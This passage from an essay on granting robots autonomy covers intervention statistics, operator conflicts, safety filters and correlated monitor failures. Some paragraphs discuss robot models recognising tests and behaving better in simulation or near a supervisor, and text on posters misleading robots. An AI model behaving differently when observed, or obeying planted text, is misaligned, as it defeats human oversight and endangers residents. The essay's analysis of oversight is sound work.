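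The limit also makes interventions too rare to be informative. A good care robot would have at most one in 400 hours, far fewer than the engine shutdowns that aviation regulators rely on. Smaller events, such as unplanned stops or wrong turns, would give the assessor more to study in that time.

The fallback condition has a similar problem. When something goes wrong, the robot must secure anything it is holding, announce its status, move to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. If the robot has had fewer than 50 such cases, one departure from this procedure puts it below the required 98%. But each case ends with a person coming to help, so a robot with 50 cases could hardly stay within the limit of one intervention unless someone decided that it was not at fault in nearly all of them.

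*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a looser standard for self-driving laboratories, where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. It recommends that a laboratory move from constant human oversight to autonomy within fixed bounds after "typically hundreds of successful operations". Three hundred successes without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 in 100, so a laboratory running 50 operations a day could still have a failure every two days. The mix of operations also matters, since 300 successful transfers of water are almost no evidence that a laboratory can safely run a reaction that can overheat.

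### The operator as signatory

The site operator and a named responsible person decide on an LEA grant. In the preprint's care home example, they also apply for it. Eide and Holt make this subject to any applicable oversight, which could include a regulator, but they do not require one. An independent assessor would evaluate the robot's general abilities, while the operator would authorise the expansion of its autonomy and collect the evidence for it.

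One reason to involve the operator is that a care home knows its residents and corridors better than an outside body would. It also has to deal with the consequences of an accident. The caps also restrain an operator that wants to move too quickly, since no number of good hours would let a robot help residents to stand without live supervision.

But within the caps, the result depends on the operator's records. Suppose a robot has completed 390 hours with one intervention when a nurse pulls it away from a resident. If the robot was at fault, it now has two interventions and needs 800 hours in total to bring its rate down to the 0.25 per 100 hours required for promotion. If the resident stepped in front of it, the intervention doesn't count and the robot can be promoted after ten more hours. The manager who decides who was at fault may also have to find staff to supervise the extra 400 hours.

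Eide and Holt propose recording CRAB's assessments on a blockchain, a shared ledger that makes later changes easy to detect. They acknowledge that this cannot establish whether an assessment was sound. The same would be true of an intervention log. A better safeguard would be for the body that examined the robot to review every disputed intervention and a sample of the others. It would need recordings to do this, but the scheme's privacy protections limit what the robot can record. The example robot relies on thermal and depth sensors, and may record ordinary video only for a limited time to diagnose faults. An operator could keep a short recording of each intervention for the assessor and delete the rest.

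*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) separates the roles more clearly, although its framework concerns AI that writes, defends and attacks software. An operator approves or carries out individual actions. A supervisor watches the system while it works within set limits and can stop it. An accountable owner sets the policy, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome, and must be organisationally independent of the team that builds or runs the AI. In a care home, a nurse could be the operator and a shift leader the supervisor. The manager who needs the robot to save staff time could not be the accountable owner. A large chain could appoint someone from its safety department, but a small home would probably need someone from outside.

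*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) makes a related suggestion for a score that measures how far a company's written lines of authority differ from its practice. The score would count only if business, technical and governance staff each confirmed it, because each group can notice errors the others would miss. Nobody has tested the method yet, and all three groups would still work for the company being scored.

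### Demotion without a decision

Under LEA, a robot that stops meeting its conditions automatically loses one autonomy level, and its grant is suspended. A minor injury or near miss also suspends the grant. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, ends the grant and must be reported. *Safe-SDL* likewise lowers a laboratory's autonomy after an incident and restores it only when staff have found the cause and verified the correction.

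An automatic rule spares a manager from deciding against the home's interest. Cruise's executives, by contrast, could choose to keep their cars on the road the day after one had dragged a pedestrian. But an automatic rule can also lead to penalties for bad luck, as the FAA recognised with small airlines. If LEA applied the same limit to every later period of 400 hours, a robot that needed an average of 0.1 interventions per 100 hours, well within the limit, would have a 6% chance of exceeding it in any one period and a 47% chance of doing so at least once in ten. A mistaken demotion does less harm than a mistaken promotion as long as staff are available to supervise the robot, but on a night shift with one nurse, the robot may have to stop.

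The larger weakness is that promotion makes problems harder to see. At A2, a supervisor notices the robot's mistakes and intervenes. At A3, the robot may be unsupervised, so the recorded intervention rate can fall even if its behaviour stays the same or gets worse. Demotion would then depend on injuries and near misses, which staff also have to notice and classify. If a near miss suspends the robot and a "procedural deviation" does not, a busy team will be tempted to use the milder label. After promotion, someone could watch the robot on a few randomly chosen shifts and compare how often it needs intervention with the rate in the log.

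### Consent, limits and fallback during a mission

A grant sets how much autonomy a robot may have, but the robot and its supervisors also have to share decisions while it works. In the strictest arrangement, a person approves each action or plan. *Safe-SDL* describes a laboratory system called Osprey, which shows its full plan, safety assessment and confidence level, then waits for approval before any hardware moves.

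This works only if the person really reviews the plan. Ghanem recommends that reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's recommendation. If a reviewer never overrules a machine known to make errors, Ghanem takes that as a sign that nobody is reviewing. For example, if 1% of a robot's proposals are wrong, 500 proposals should contain about five bad ones, and the chance that they contain none is less than 1%. A supervisor who has approved all 500 has almost certainly missed at least one. Asking for more approvals would probably make this worse, because people pay less attention when nearly every request is fine.

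Some actions also happen too fast for a person to approve each one. One way of making new materials heats them above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. For such cases, Ghanem recommends that the accountable owner approve a set of actions in advance, chosen mainly because they are easy to reverse. The machine acts freely within that set, while a supervisor can stop it and checks a sample of its actions afterwards. Only a person can decide to expand the set, and that person's name is recorded.

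Software can enforce parts of the envelope. In *Safe-SDL*, a filter compares each command with a measure of how far the system is from danger, *h*, and changes the command as little as possible to keep *h* from falling below zero. In the simplest version, *h* may fall no faster than a fixed multiple of its current value:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

Suppose a reactor must stay below 100°C, *h* is 100 minus its temperature, and *γ* is 0.1 per minute. The temperature may then rise by at most 1°C a minute at 90°C, and by 0.1°C a minute at 99°C. If the AI's command would raise the temperature by 5°C a minute at 90°C, the filter reduces the rise to 1°C a minute. The laboratory's safety engineers and compliance staff define these limits, while the scientists decide what to investigate, so the people who want a result quickly do not set the limits alone.

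*Safe-SDL* also illustrates a check before the action starts. An AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once, a simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300°C, and the system rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes. Both checks depend on accurate information about what is in the reactor. In another case, an automated laboratory made a by-product with the same mass as the intended compound, and the system carried on with the wrong material because its instrument could not tell them apart.

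In the last arrangement, the machine reduces its own autonomy. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and lets it resume by itself once the area is clear. Resuming does not expand the robot's autonomy if its existing approval allows it. But the same model directs the robot's work and decides whether the person has left, so one mistake could affect both tasks.

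Ghanem gives a formula for this danger. Let *b* be the chance that one system makes an error in a given situation, and *t* the chance that the system checking it misses the error. The share of all situations that end with an uncaught error is then:

average(*b* × *t*) = average(*b*) × average(*t*) + covariance(*b*, *t*)

Suppose a robot makes a dangerous choice in 2% of situations and its monitor misses 5% of such choices. If their failures are unrelated, an error goes uncaught in one situation in 1,000. If all the failures instead occur in the same tenth of situations, such as dim corridors, the robot is wrong there 20% of the time and the monitor misses half of its errors. The averages are the same, but an error now goes uncaught in one situation in 100, ten times as often. Ghanem expects AI models that share training data to fail in the same situations. Tests on pairs of models support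 this, although nobody has measured it across a whole system. A separate laser scanner that stops the robot near people would be less likely to fail in the same situations as the model.

### The price of separate evidence for every site

Collecting the evidence site by site would be expensive. If a robot delivers meals for three hours a day, 400 supervised hours take about four and a half months, and the 1,200 hours that the limit actually requires take more than a year. Even at 400 hours per home, a chain with 50 care homes and one robot in each would need 20,000 supervised hours for this task, and would have to start again for the next task. It might reasonably decide to keep its staff and not use the robots, or to leave the robots at A2 and supervise them badly.

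The chain could instead pool its records, as airlines do for engines. If the 50 robots were identical, 24 hours from each would add up to 1,200 hours. But a good average can hide a problem at one home, such as a steep ramp or a glass door that the robot cannot detect. A shorter local trial would find most such hazards. If a hazard causes trouble once every 20 hours on average, a 60-hour trial at the site has a 95% chance of revealing it. Trials of that length in all 50 homes would total 3,000 hours, less than a sixth of what LEA would require, and would support a tighter bound on the average rate. Aviation has long combined evidence in this way, with separate approvals for the aircraft type and the airline.

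### Robots run by frontier models

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, safety researchers who are launching a laboratory called Convergent Robotics, doubt that existing tests can show that robots run by the most advanced AI models are safe. Simulation is the cheapest way to test rare events, but language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and the researchers expect robot models to learn what a simulated room looks like. A model might then behave better in the simulation than in a real kitchen. Tests on real robots are slow and expensive, and nobody can ethically stage some of the most important situations, such as a child reaching for a knife.

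Supervised work at a real site, as in LEA, avoids the artificial look of a simulation, but it has a weaker form of the same problem because a model that can recognise a test might also notice the supervisor standing beside it. Error-free hours are even weaker evidence that a robot can withstand deliberate attacks. Alt and colleagues describe trials in which text on posters and bags misled real robots, so a care home could record 1,200 error-free hours because nobody had yet put up such a poster.

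They also point out that a fleet of robots is harder to correct than a chatbot. Its owner may have to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes to shut robots down or reconfigure them. A permanent network connection would make this faster but would give attackers a way in.

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single software update could make millions of robots serve an adversary who uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Their suggested policies include letting robots receive updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. They also suggest forbidding AGI from building or downloading a robot's control software unless a person directly authorises and supervises it.

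The charging-station rule could also help authorisers, although RAND proposes it for security. If an update has to pass through a known station, someone can hold it there until the approval arrives. Urgent corrections would also be slower, so RAND would keep an encrypted channel for human controllers and require a way to shut robots down remotely. A malfunctioning robot would first avoid people, then critical infrastructure, and then go somewhere safe to wait for repair. With the charging-station rule and remote shutdown, an authoriser could stop a fleet quickly but take more time over software changes, which suits the different risks of the two decisions.

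RAND and Wybe Labs disagree about what to restrict. Eide and Holt accept that a robot may be able to do far more than its grant permits, and rely on the grant to limit what it does. Vermeer and colleagues want a robot to have only the hardware and software its job requires, and want regulators to ask for a justification of each added capability, because a grant does not restrain a robot that has been hijacked. A hacked humanoid with strong hands could do a great deal of damage, while a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do little.

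Limiting what a general-purpose robot can do removes much of its value. A home that could have used one humanoid for meals, laundry and cleaning might need three specialised machines. Vermeer and colleagues accept that few, if any, such restrictions have no economic cost, and that inspectors would struggle to check so many robots. They also expect some companies to design robots that meet the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. A ban on AGI in robot controllers would be especially vulnerable to this, because a model's sellers would be best placed to argue that it falls short of AGI.
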